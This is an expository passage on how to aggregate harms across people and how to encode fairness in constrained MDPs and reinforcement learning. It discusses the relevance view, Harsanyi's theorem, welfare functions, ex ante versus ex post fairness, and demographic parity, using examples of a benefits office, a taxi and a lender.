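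Summed costs easily fit both judgements. The five million risks have an expected cost of five deaths, which is more than the cost of one. The headaches have an even higher total cost if h is greater than a millionth of D, as it seems to be for a person who would run a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a headache. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, reply that people weigh the same small risk differently in the two comparisons.

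Norcross also appeals to speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, yet most people see no duty to impose it, so they already accept some deaths for the convenience of many. He argues that it doesn't matter that nobody can name the victims in advance, because a law ordering the execution of two people to be drawn at random from the electoral roll next week would be no better than a law that named them.

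The speed-limit comparison is weaker evidence for adding harms across people than it looks. Most drivers gain time in exchange for a small risk to themselves, so they may be weighing a risk and a benefit within their own lives. Norcross answers that some victims gain nothing, such as people who never go near cars but die from their pollution. This is a good reply, but it also gives people a reason to reconsider their view of speed limits.

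### Higher ranks and caps

Suppose a designer accepts the relevance view and looks for costs that express it. Tomlin's own test cases use three harms and three assumptions. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, and no number of mild impairments outweighs a death. Write D, s and m for the costs of a death, a severe impairment and a mild one. The first two assumptions require

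$$10s>D\quad\text{and}\quad 10m>s,\quad\text{so}\quad 100m>10s>D.$$

A hundred mild impairments then outweigh a death, which the third assumption forbids. No table of fixed costs satisfies all three assumptions, although the conflict never arises in a problem with too few people for the impairments to outweigh a death.

If the cost of a death, D, is infinite, mild impairments never outweigh a death, but neither do severe ones. A thousand deaths also cost the same as one. Any finite budget forbids every policy with the slightest chance of a death, so if every policy carries some chance, the budget forbids them all.

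The designer could instead use a lexical rule, which ranks a graver harm above any number of lesser ones. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites as an example Parfit's view that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. He argues that such rankings run into trouble when the graver harm is possible but not certain.

For Tomlin's three harms, there is also no acceptable place to draw the line. If only death is above it, no number of severe impairments can outweigh a death. If death and severe impairment are both above it, no number of mild impairments can outweigh a severe one. With no line, enough mild impairments outweigh a death.

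An ordinary sum is enough to compare headaches and deaths when they are the only harms and are certain. If at most ten billion people can each have one headache, setting the cost of a death at more than ten billion times the cost of a headache gives every death priority over all the headaches together.

A third option is to cap the total cost of mild impairments. Suppose a death costs 100, a severe impairment 11 and a mild one 1.2, and the cap is 50. Ten severe impairments then cost 110, more than a death, and ten mild ones cost 12, more than a severe one. No number of mild impairments can reach the 100 for a death, so all three assumptions hold.

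The cap fails in larger cases. Five severe impairments cost 55, and under the cap not even a billion mild ones can outweigh them. On the relevance view, sixty mild ones would be enough, since they cost 60 × 1.2 = 72. Mild impairments can also still change the outcome for a dying person, because five severe impairments do not outweigh a death by themselves, but adding the capped total for mild ones brings the cost to 105, which does.

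A cap also complicates a sequential problem, because the agent's state must include a running total to show when the maximum has been reached. After that point, causing additional mild impairments adds no further cost.

### One life and many lives

Taurek objects to adding the losses of different people, but when one person has many headaches, that person bears the total. Tomlin, citing Scanlon and Temkin, notes that a lifetime of untreated minor ailments may be relevant to a death even if no single ailment is. In the benefits office, forty lost weeks for one family can mean eviction, while one lost week for each of forty families may mean forty late bills.

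A CMDP can capture this difference by giving each person a separate cost and budget. It then adds up each person's harms over time, but never adds harms across people. Suppose a headache has a cost of 1, a death has a cost of 1,000,000 and everyone has a budget of 100. Then, as most people would want, any number of people may have up to 100 headaches each, but the agent may not follow a policy under which anyone is certain to die.

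Separate budgets give a worse answer for paralysis. If paralysis has a cost of 300,000, a budget of 100 per person forbids both letting one person die and leaving others to become paralysed, so an agent that must do one or the other for certain has no permitted policy. Raising everyone's budget to 300,000 lets the agent leave a billion people to become paralysed, but it still may not let one person die for certain to prevent this. At 1,000,000, both options are within budget, and the agent chooses between them by reward. No setting of separate budgets lets many cases of paralysis outweigh a death while ensuring that headaches never do.

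The budgets also limit only expected harm. Someone with a budget of 1 may have one headache or run a one-in-a-million risk of death. If five million people run that risk, all are within budget, and about five die.

Separate budgets express Taurek's coin toss exactly. Each of the six people is assigned a cost of 1 if that person dies and a budget of one half. If the agent saves the five with probability q, David's expected cost is q and each of the others has an expected cost of 1 − q. Everyone is within budget only when q is one half. No single reward can require the agent to randomise like this.

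Adding harms within a life is also open to dispute. Temkin's argument relies on the claim that two years of torture in a very long life are worse than a slightly painful hangnail throughout it. Norcross answers with two imaginary people. Lisa lives for 1,000 years, two in torture and the rest in bliss, while Bart lives for 100 years with a hangnail. Norcross supposes that these lives are equally good. He then extends both to 11,000 years, giving Lisa 10,000 more years of bliss and Bart 10,900 more years with his hangnail. He supposes that these extensions are equally good too, and concludes that neither life is worse. He assumes that equally good parts make equally good lives, as does anyone who sums costs over time. People who think that torture can spoil the years around it have reason to doubt this.

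### When one claim changes the weight of another

On the relevance view, how much a claim counts depends on which other claims are present. If an agent can save either ten people from severe impairment or a hundred from mild impairment, it should save the hundred. If it can instead also choose to save one person from death, the mild impairments become irrelevant, the ten severe ones outweigh the death, and the agent should save the ten. Fixed costs can't express this reversal, because adding an option never changes the order of the other two.

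Parfit, Norcross and others have objected to such reversals. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that saving people from mild impairment instead of saving the dying person would disrespect that person, but saving people from severe impairment would not. Their view still requires circular choices when the groups compete two at a time. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this causes.

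A per-step cost may depend on the state, so a designer can imitate the reversal. If the state lists everyone in need, she can set the cost of leaving a mild impairment untreated at 1.2 when nobody is dying and 0 when somebody is. But she must then decide, for every combination of claims, which ones count, and Tomlin argues that the obvious rules all give badly wrong results.

One rule counts a claim only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim anyone has. Suppose a lifeboat is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment rather than ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the hundred. Under this rule, the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe ones outweigh the single death. The dying person's presence therefore makes her group lose priority, and the boat must turn around to save the ten.

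The second rule compares each claim only with those on the opposing side. Suppose ten people with severe impairments narrowly outweigh one dying person. Now add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion mild impairments to the other. The one added to the dying person's side counts because it is compared with severe impairments, while the billion don't count because they are compared with a death. The agent may now have to switch to the dying person's side. Tomlin was willing to accept the relevance view until he found these cases. Mann answers him in *The relevance view* by defending the second rule.

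Combining decisions causes a different problem, which Joe Horton raised in 2018. In Hart's version, group A is one person facing death, B is five people who will each lose a limb, C is a hundred people facing paraplegia, and D is a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Four lost limbs balance a death, four lost fingers balance a case of paraplegia, and lost fingers are irrelevant to a death. The total costs of the harms to the four groups are a, b, c and d.

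| Choice | Group to save on the relevance view | What fixed costs would require |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | b > a |
| C or D | D | d > c |
| A or D | A | a > d |
| B or C | C | c > b |

Adding the first two inequalities gives b + d > a + c, and adding the last two gives a + c > b + d. No fixed costs can satisfy both. Hart concludes that every view of this type must sometimes let two losing groups win when combined. He accepts this, and proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. In a choice between A with C and B with D, this matches the lost limbs with cases of paraplegia and leaves the death unopposed, so the agent should save A and C.

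Horton finds this absurd. He imagines one pair of buttons for A and B and another for C and D. A person whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once should press B and then D, but with slightly longer arms she would be permitted to press A and C together. Hart replies that the length of her arms is irrelevant, because the two choices form one decision only if choosing in one pair limits what she can choose in the other.

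Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases involving risk to make a related argument against every view that adds only some claims. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that these views really conflict with certain principles about choosing over time, and that those principles are doubtful anyway. A designer who applies such a view to a sequential agent still has to decide which of the agent's steps belong to one decision. If she sums fixed costs instead, she can avoid the question, because the total is the same however the steps are grouped.

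The question is hardest when people compete only for money or staff time. Tomlin describes a hospital with $1 million, two patients who each need a $500,000 operation to survive, and a billion people who each need a headache pill costing a tenth of a cent. The money covers either both operations or all the pills. But the hospital can afford to treat any two of these people, so no two of them compete directly. Voorhoeve's procedure applies only to claims that cannot both be met, so it gives no answer here.

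The simplest extension compares every claim with the strongest one in the whole group. Tomlin tests it on a case with a dying patient who is cheap to save, some severe impairments that are very expensive to treat, and a great many mild ones that are cheap to treat. Under this rule, the hospital saves the dying patient and spends the rest of its money on a few severe impairments. It ignores the mild ones because they are too minor to count against a death, even though it has already prevented that death.

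## How harm is spread across people

Even when every harm is the same size, it can matter who bears it. The best-known argument for adding up such harms anyway is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Skalse and Abate state it, each member of a group has a utility function, and so does the group as a whole. All of them judge a lottery by its expected utility. The theorem needs one more assumption: if two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, they also have the same expected utility for the group. It follows that, apart from a constant, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

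$$U_G=\sum_i w_i\,U_i.$$

The last assumption makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two lotteries, and so is the group's. A biased coin also averages the two values, with weights set by the bias. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

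Skalse and Abate prove a result of the same form, that a single reward can replace several only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. Here the outcomes are the agent's possible histories, and a person's utility is the total reward that person receives. The result needed a separate proof because there can be infinitely many histories, and an agent's policies produce only some of the lotteries over them. So a designer who wants one cost to cover everybody, and who judges policies only by each person's expected cost, has to add up personal costs with fixed weights.

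### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group should not judge lotteries by expected utility alone. Suppose the benefits office has one grant left, and Ann and Ben have equally good claims to it. Giving it outright to Ann seems as good as giving it to Ben. Tossing a fair coin seems better than either, because it gives both a chance.

No single expected cost can agree with all of this. As with any mixture, the coin's expected cost is the average of the costs of the two outright awards, so if those two costs are equal, the coin's expected cost is the same.

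Separate budgets solve the problem as they did for Taurek's rescue. If going without the grant costs each person 1 and each has a budget of 0.5, only a fair coin flip keeps both within budget. A designer who wants some leeway can set both budgets at 0.6, which permits any lottery that gives each person at least a 40 percent chance of the grant.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that Diamond's description of the outcomes leaves out how the grant was awarded. On their view, Ann getting the grant after a fair toss is a different and better outcome than Ann getting it as a favour. A designer can reflect this by making the toss a separate action with a cost of 0 and giving each outright award a cost of 1. A single cost then ranks the toss first. But an agent that chose between the two outright awards at random would give Ann and Ben the same chances and still incur a cost of 1. The cost would depend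 on how the agent randomised, which the claimants have no reason to care about.

Diamond's view faces another difficulty after the toss. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, giving her the grant is again an outright award. If a toss is always better than an outright award, the office should keep tossing and never hand over the grant. To stop, the office has to give weight to the chance Ben had before the toss.

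The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that gives one unit of reward at each step to one of two people and tries to make the lower of their expected totals as high as possible. If neither has a head start, the only best policy that ignores the past is a fair coin at every step. If one of them starts with an advantage of α, the agent should favour the other with probability

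$$\frac12+\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}\,\alpha,$$

as long as this is no more than 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the probability is about 0.56. But an agent that makes a new plan at every step treats the advantage as past, goes back to a fair coin, and never makes up for it. An agent that always plans from the original start keeps favouring the second person indefinitely. Fair chances are therefore fair as seen from some moment, and the designer has to choose which.

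### Four welfare functions

A *social welfare function* turns a list of individual results into one score for the group. Suppose the office can choose among four policies, each spending more of the caseworkers' time on Ann's difficult claim than the last. The table shows how many weeks' income Ann and Ben can each expect in a year, and the score each policy gets under four common functions.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Utilitarian (sum) | Maximin (lowest) | Gini (¾ lowest + ¼ highest) | Nash (product) |
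|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 44 | 4 | 13 | 160 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 15 | 288 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 | 34 | 14 | 15.5 | 280 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 225 |

Policy 1 ranks first under the utilitarian sum, policy 2 under Nash welfare, policy 3 under Gini welfare and policy 4 under maximin. The top policy under each function would stay the same if the office could also mix the policies at random.

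The sum is impartial, but it gives Ann only four weeks because each week she gains takes two from Ben. Maximin, which Cousins and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls, has the opposite fault. It favors moving from policy 3 to policy 4, which gives Ann one more week but takes five from Ben. They think maximin may serve people who are very hard to help while leaving everyone else worse off. Gini welfare sorts the results from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight, so it helps the worse-off person up to a point. Nash welfare does too, because an extra week raises the product more when it goes to the person with fewer weeks.

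Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for Nash welfare from four axioms:

- A change that helps someone and hurts nobody must raise the score.
- The score must not depend on which person is which.
- If one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must score the same as it does.
- The ranking of two policies must depend only on the ratio between each person's results under them.

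They prove that, with at least four actions in every state, only Nash welfare and scores that rank policies in the same order satisfy all four axioms. Maximin violates the first axiom, because giving Ben extra weeks under policy 4 leaves the lowest result at 15.

Gini welfare violates the last condition. If the office counts Ben's income in half-weeks, his numbers double, and policy 1 moves into first place with a Gini score of 23. The Nash ranking stays the same. This stability is an advantage if nobody can compare Ann's losses with Ben's, but a week's income is a unit they share. Nash welfare then treats a rise from one week to two as just as important as a rise from twenty to forty. It also gives a score of zero to every policy that leaves anyone with nothing, however the others do.

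A weighted sum with fixed weights of 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben would also put policy 3 first, but it would still favour Ann under a policy that left Ben worse off. The Gini function always gives the larger weight to whoever has less. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the Gini score is the lowest of the weighted sums obtained by assigning the same weights to people in every possible order. For policy 3, the two sums are 15.5 and 18.5, so the Gini score is 15.5.

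Setting a minimum Gini score therefore means setting the same minimum for each of those sums, and each of these minimums is an ordinary linear constraint. There are two constraints for two people, but 3,628,800 for ten if the designer writes them all out. A minimum Nash score, such as a product of at least 250, generally requires infinitely many linear constraints because the set of results that meet it has a curved boundary. A finite number of budgets can only approximate that boundary.

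Policy 2, which has the highest Nash welfare, also shows why searching for the right weights may fail. It gives the same results as following policy 1 a fifth of the time and policy 3 the rest. Policy 2 gets the top score only if Ann's weight is twice Ben's, and with weights of 2 and 1, policies 1, 2 and 3 all score 48. So no single reward built from Ann's and Ben's results can make policy 2 the only top scorer.

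### A floor for everyone

One distributive requirement fits the form of a CMDP exactly. Suppose nobody's expected income may fall below f weeks. If r_i is person i's income at each step, that person's expected total is linear in the occupancy measure, as every expected total is. The lowest total reaches the floor exactly when all of them do:

$$\min_i V_i(\pi)\ge f\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ge f\;\text{ for every } i.$$

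One linear constraint per person can accurately express a minimum that everyone must receive. If each person is entitled to 52 weeks' income and must receive at least ten, the constraint is that no one loses more than 42 weeks' income in total.

A floor of ten weeks excludes policy 1 on its own. If the office then maximises total income and may mix policies, it follows policy 1 with probability 0.4 and policy 3 with probability 0.6. On average, Ann gets exactly ten weeks and Ben gets 28. Each further week guaranteed to Ann takes two from Ben and so lowers the total by one, which makes the shadow price of the floor one week. The floor gives the office no reason to help Ann beyond ten weeks, even if she is still much worse off than Ben.

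A computer can apply maximin by treating the floor f as another unknown and finding the highest value that some policy meets, which is again a linear program. In the example, that value is 15. A fixed floor, by contrast, rules out every policy if even one claimant cannot reach it under any of them.

### Expected results and actual results

A floor on people's expected outcomes can still leave some of them with nothing. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example. A robot taxi has three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each, since driving between them takes an interval.

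A lottery that serves only A with probability 0.4 and only B with probability 0.6 gives each neighbourhood 1.2 expected rides, which is more than the one ride each could have for certain. But one neighbourhood always ends up with no rides. The lottery is better under ex ante fairness, which is judged by expectations, while one ride each is better under ex post fairness, which is judged by what people end up with.

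Write G for the list of totals that people in fact receive and W for the welfare function. The two standards are then

$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(G)\big].$$

The first applies W to each person's expected result, and the second is the expected value of W across the possible results. When W is the lowest total, the lottery scores 1.2 on the first and 0 on the second, while one ride each scores 1 on both. For the functions in the table, the second score is never higher than the first, provided Nash welfare takes the appropriate root of the product. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) states the contrast in terms of costs, as the largest expected cost versus the expected largest cost.

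Even over repeated draws, people with equal expected shares can receive unequal amounts. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) considers goods that arrive one at a time, and shows that giving each to a recipient drawn at random makes everyone's expected share exactly fair. If the office hands out ten grants this way, Ann and Ben can each expect five, but there is an 11 percent chance that one of them gets two or fewer. Randomising does not help with guarantees that must hold in every outcome, because if a random rule can meet such a guarantee against inputs fixed in advance, some rule without randomness can meet it too.

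Ex post fairness also requires more of the agent while it works. In *Fair Prophets* (2026), an agent divides a limited budget among people whose needs it learns one by one. It can be fair ex ante by balancing only what people can expect, but to be fair ex post it has to balance what they actually get in each run, so its choices also depend on how much of the budget remains when later needs appear.

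Under an ex post measure of fairness, Diamond's coin toss cannot score higher than both outright awards, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Budgets on expected losses do not distinguish ten coin tosses from giving ten grants to Ann and Ben in turn, even though only taking turns guarantees an equal split. A designer who wants both fair chances and fair results therefore needs personal budgets to make the chances fair, and a state that includes what each person has received so far to make the results fair.

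Fair chances and equal outcomes matter in different situations. If an office has only one grant to give to Ann or Ben, one of them must lose, and the most it can offer both is a fair chance. If it has ten grants, it can give them five each, and Ann would have good reason to complain if it tossed a coin for each grant and she ended up with two.

### Harm measured from a default

Beckers and colleagues keep the sum to begin with and change what goes into it. They compare each person's result with a *default utility*, a level that is reasonable to expect in the situation. Suppose an action causes an outcome with utility u(o), another action would have led to u(o′), and the default is d. The harm is then

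$$\max\big(0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big).$$

If several alternatives qualify, only the one that gives the largest harm counts. In the simplest example, a diner's meal costs $100 and the customary tip is $20. If she has only $5 on her, tipping all of it does no harm, because she could not have tipped more. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm.

The default changes the verdict in a well-known case. Five hospital patients will each die without a different organ, and surgeons could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. Adding up utilities favours killing him. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that all six continue in their present state of health. Against that default, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so leaving him alone causes less total harm.

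This depends entirely on the default. Elsewhere, Beckers and colleagues choose being cured as the default because effective treatments exist. They reject a rival account that uses no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. If the default for the five patients were a successful transplant, sparing Billy would count as causing the harm of five deaths. Anyone applying the formula must therefore first decide what people may reasonably expect. For a benefits office, an obvious default is the income the law entitles each claimant to, but the arithmetic doesn't supply that default, which comes from the claimants' rights.

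The default also affects decisions under risk. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery brings a full cure (utility 1) but has a small probability p of causing death (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If the patient has got used to the medication, so that the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is better.

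#### Weighting the probabilities

Beckers and colleagues think expected harm can still give answers most people reject. In their example, driving at 80 percent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death, but people prefer cars that drive at the limit. They suggest multiplying each harm by w(p), a weight that depends on its probability p, instead of by p itself. If w is zero for the tiny risk of a crash, the faster car has the lower weighted harm. But people may be wrong to ignore that risk, and a designer who uses the same weight would then repeat their mistake.

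Weights can also express a dislike of singling people out. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, and another gives each of a thousand people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same harm. Expected harm is 1 in both cases. Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research in which people found it especially troubling to concentrate all the risk on one victim. They report a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to add up the weighted probabilities:

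$$w(p_1)+w(p_2)+\dots+w(p_n).$$

With w(p) = p², the certain victim scores 1 and the spread risk scores 0.001, as the research would suggest. But Heidari and colleagues use weights that increase small probabilities. If w(0.001) is 0.002 and w(1) is 1, spreading the risk scores 2, so singling out one victim looks better.

Squaring the probabilities also ranks Diamond's coin toss above awarding the grant outright. If Ann goes without the grant with probability p, the score is p² + (1 − p)², which is one half for a fair coin and 1 for either outright award. This score is still a sum over people, but it is no longer an expected cost because each term is nonlinear in the policy's probabilities.

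A further problem with Beckers and colleagues' own formula is that its result can depend on how finely an analyst describes the possible situations, because it applies the weight to the probability of each one. If the weight squares the probability, one situation with probability 0.2 counts for 0.04. If the analyst describes it in more detail, as two situations with probability 0.1 each, they count for 0.02 together, even though the harm is the same.

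#### The penalty for harming one group

Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total harm is 1,000 units whoever they are. But Beckers and colleagues say people would feel quite differently if all the victims came from one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans, than if they had been picked at random.

The proposed remedy requires the designer to list groups in advance. The total is the sum of everyone's harm, plus a fixed penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than β. Say a group has 5,000 members, β is 0.1 and α is 500. If all 1,000 victims belong to the group, its average harm is 0.2 against 0.01 for the population, and the total rises to 1,500. If the office draws the victims at random, every group has an expected average of 0.01 and the total stays at 1,000.

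The first part of this score is still a sum, but the penalty is not. If two policies each put all the harm on a different group of 5,000 people, both score 1,500. A coin toss between them gives each group an expected average of 0.1, which is only 0.09 above the population's, so the penalty disappears and the coin toss scores 1,000. No expected cost can give a mixture of two policies a lower score than both of them.

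The condition that triggers the penalty is linear, though. For each group, a designer can define a per-step cost as the group's average harm at that step minus the population's average harm, and set its budget at β. If α is larger than any possible total harm, minimising the formula gives the same result as minimising summed harm within those budgets, provided some policy meets them. If no policy does, the CMDP has no solution, while the formula ranks policies by summed harm alone. With a smaller α, a policy that exceeds a budget can still minimise the formula if it reduces summed harm enough to offset the penalty. For example, if α is 500, the office would rather harm 1,000 members of one group than 1,501 people at random.

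The protection also doesn't rule out a coin toss between the two groups, because the formula uses expected harm. One group is still certain to bear all the harm, and people who object to concentrating harm on a group are unlikely to find that acceptable just because the group is chosen by chance.

### Training agents for nonlinear welfare

A researcher can give the learning algorithm the welfare function itself instead of turning fairness into costs. This is quite practical when the welfare function is applied to expected results. Cousins and colleagues show that if the environment is known and the welfare function is concave and changes smoothly enough, a computer can find a nearly optimal occupancy measure in polynomial time. But the usual method of improving a policy bit by bit can fail. In their two-person example, it can switch forever between giving everything to one person and giving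 everything to the other, because each new policy overcorrects for the last.

*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does not require a known environment. Its algorithm learns from a fixed set of records, as a benefits office might learn from past claims without experimenting on new claimants. It chooses an occupancy measure and gives each person a variable k_i, which must equal that person's expected total. It maximises a welfare score minus a penalty for straying too far from the recorded behaviour. One such score is Σ log k_i, which ranks results the same way as the Nash product.

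During training, each person's multiplier acts as a weight. With Nash welfare, this weight settles at 1/k_i, so people with lower totals get more weight. As with the multipliers in a CMDP, a designer cannot simply fix these final weights and maximise the weighted sum. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the best Nash policy takes one of two actions about 58 percent of the time, but with the final weights fixed, both actions score the same. The penalty for deviating from the records breaks the tie, but the designer would still have to find the weights first.

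The test of the algorithm used a small map of four rooms with three goals, each counting for a different person, and 300 recorded random walks. It measured equality with Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same and one third when one of three people gets everything.

| Policy | Total reward | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded random walks | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained for the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
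| Trained for Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Near-perfect equality cost about 5 percent of the total. The algorithm needs only one extra number per person, so adding people is cheap.

Mandal and Gan prove that when an agent learns an unknown environment by trial and error, the shortfall in Nash welfare during learning can grow exponentially with the number of people. This does not happen with maximin or Gini welfare. Part of the growth comes from the units, because they measure Nash welfare as a product, which can be as large as Hⁿ if each of n people can receive up to H.

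Ex post welfare is harder to optimize, even when everything is known. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare of actual totals. This holds even in a deterministic environment, because the task includes allocating indivisible goods.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by assuming that the number of people is small and the welfare function is smooth. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for every combination of state, time left and each person's total so far, rounding the totals to keep the number of combinations finite. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole numbers, the bound on its running time allows for 10,000 combinations of totals for two people and ten billion for five. A graphics processor ran the calculation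 about 560 times faster than an ordinary processor. Since each additional person multiplies the combinations by 100, that speed-up offsets the extra computation for little more than one additional person.

In a simulation of a taxi serving several queues of passengers on a 15-by-15 grid, the algorithm reached an average Nash score of 2.31 with five queues, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative and 0 for a policy trained on an equally weighted sum. With two queues and maximin as the goal, however, it scored 3.00, while a simple method that alternates between the best policies for each queue scored 4.07. The algorithm's guarantee requires much finer rounding than to whole numbers.

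*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid retraining by leaving a trained policy unchanged and adding a second network. This network estimates how much each action would improve Gini welfare and shifts the policy's probabilities accordingly. In one test, an agent harvests four crops that grow back at different rates, and fairness means an even harvest. The table gives the results for agents based on PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

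| Agent | Total harvest | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same agent with shifted probabilities | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained for Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total but did almost nothing for the worst crop. It worked better in a simulation of sea otters and abalone, where the adjusted agents protected the scarcer species best. Training for Gini welfare from the start helped the worst crop but reduced the harvest by 31 percent. With two other learning algorithms, the same training left the worst crop at 0.05 or less, so choosing a fair objective does not ensure that training finds a fair policy.

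Siddique and colleagues' method also optimises a different goal from the one they state. Their stated goal is the welfare of expected results, which they say is the only one that properly guarantees fair treatment. But their method rewards the agent at each step for the increase in the welfare of the totals so far. These rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals, so the agent maximises the expected welfare of results. For the taxi's lottery between two neighbourhoods, with maximin as the welfare function, the welfare of expected results is 1.2 and the expected welfare of results is 0.

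## Equal rates between groups

Welfare functions compare individuals, but most research on fair machine learning compares groups and asks how often members of each get a favourable decision. Two standards are common. *Demographic parity* requires an office to approve the same share of applicants from each group. *Equal opportunity* requires this only for applicants who qualify. For groups A and B, the two standards are

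$$P(\text{approved}\mid A)=P(\text{approved}\mid B),$$
$$P(\text{approved}\mid A,\text{ qualified})=P(\text{approved}\mid B,\text{ qualified}).$$

Suppose 100 people from each group claim a benefit, and 80 in group A but 50 in group B are eligible. An office that pays exactly the eligible people satisfies equal opportunity, because it pays all of them in both groups. It violates demographic parity, because it approves 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B. To close that gap, it would have to refuse eligible people in group A, pay ineligible people in group B, or both.

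Both standards concern probabilities, so a few decisions cannot show whether an office meets them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the example of a company that interviews three candidates from each group and hires one from A and two from B. The gap of one third means little with so few candidates, but the same gap after 1,000 candidates suggests bias.

### Parity over a sequence of decisions

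In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) extend both standards to Markov decision processes. They separate the decision-maker's reward from the benefit ρ(s, a) that a person receives at each step. In their main example, the reward is a bank's risk-adjusted profit, and the benefit is 1 whenever the bank offers a loan. Each run of the process follows one person, who belongs to one of the groups from the start. Demographic parity requires people in both groups to have the same expected total benefit. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who are qualified at the start.

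Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of the population. Demographic parity then becomes

$$\frac{1}{p_A}\sum_{s\in A,\,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)\;-\;\frac{1}{p_B}\sum_{s\in B,\,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,\rho(s,a)=0.$$

The shares are constants, because no policy can change who enters the process. The left-hand side is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, so a designer can treat it as a single expected cost. If a quarter of applicants belong to group B, the cost is 4/3 for a loan to a member of A and −4 for a loan to a member of B. One budget on this cost and another on its negative keep the gap within any chosen tolerance in both directions.

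The formula works because the state at every step shows which group the person started in. If people can change groups, the designer has to record their starting group in the state. When the environment is finite and known, Wen and colleagues prove that a linear program finds the best policy that satisfies parity, if one exists.

### When no policy achieves parity

Sometimes no deterministic policy gives two groups equal total benefits. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a member of the majority receives nothing at the first step and a benefit of 1 at every later step, whatever the policy. With a discount factor of one half, the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which comes to 1. For a member of the minority, the decision-maker can choose either no benefit at all or a benefit of 2 at every later step, so the total is either 0 or 2. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected total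 of 1, but each member of the minority still gets either nothing or twice what a member of the majority gets.

If the benefit of 2 is changed to 0, the minority gets nothing under any policy while the majority still gets 1, so parity is impossible. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* that the smallest achievable gap can be arbitrarily large, even if the designer may use a different policy for each group. In their example, one group starts in a state that gives a reward, the other starts in a state that does not, and neither group leaves its state. A CMDP with a parity constraint then has no solution unless the designer widens the tolerance to cover the gap.

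Parity is always possible when the benefit depends only on the action, as with loan offers. A bank satisfies it by giving every applicant the same chance of a loan regardless of their circumstances, even if that chance is zero. Parity limits the difference between groups but not how well either group does, so a designer who cares about both also needs to set a minimum benefit for each group.

Wen and colleagues tested their constraints in a simulation based on American credit scores, in which a refusal can make it harder for an applicant to repay later loans. They allowed a gap of 0.1 between White applicants and a minority group of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The table shows the bank's reward and the gap in benefits under four kinds of policy.

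| Policy | Reward, demographic parity | Gap | Reward, equal opportunity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint, ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Constraint assumes applicants never change | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Constraint allows for change | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Same chance for every applicant | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Parity cost the bank very little here. Accounting for how decisions affect applicants also made only a modest difference, since the policy that ignored these effects missed the limit by 0.04 under one standard and 0.01 under the other. The researchers chose some parameters by hand, including how much a refusal hurts, so a real lender might see larger or smaller effects.

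### Equal at every step, unequal overall

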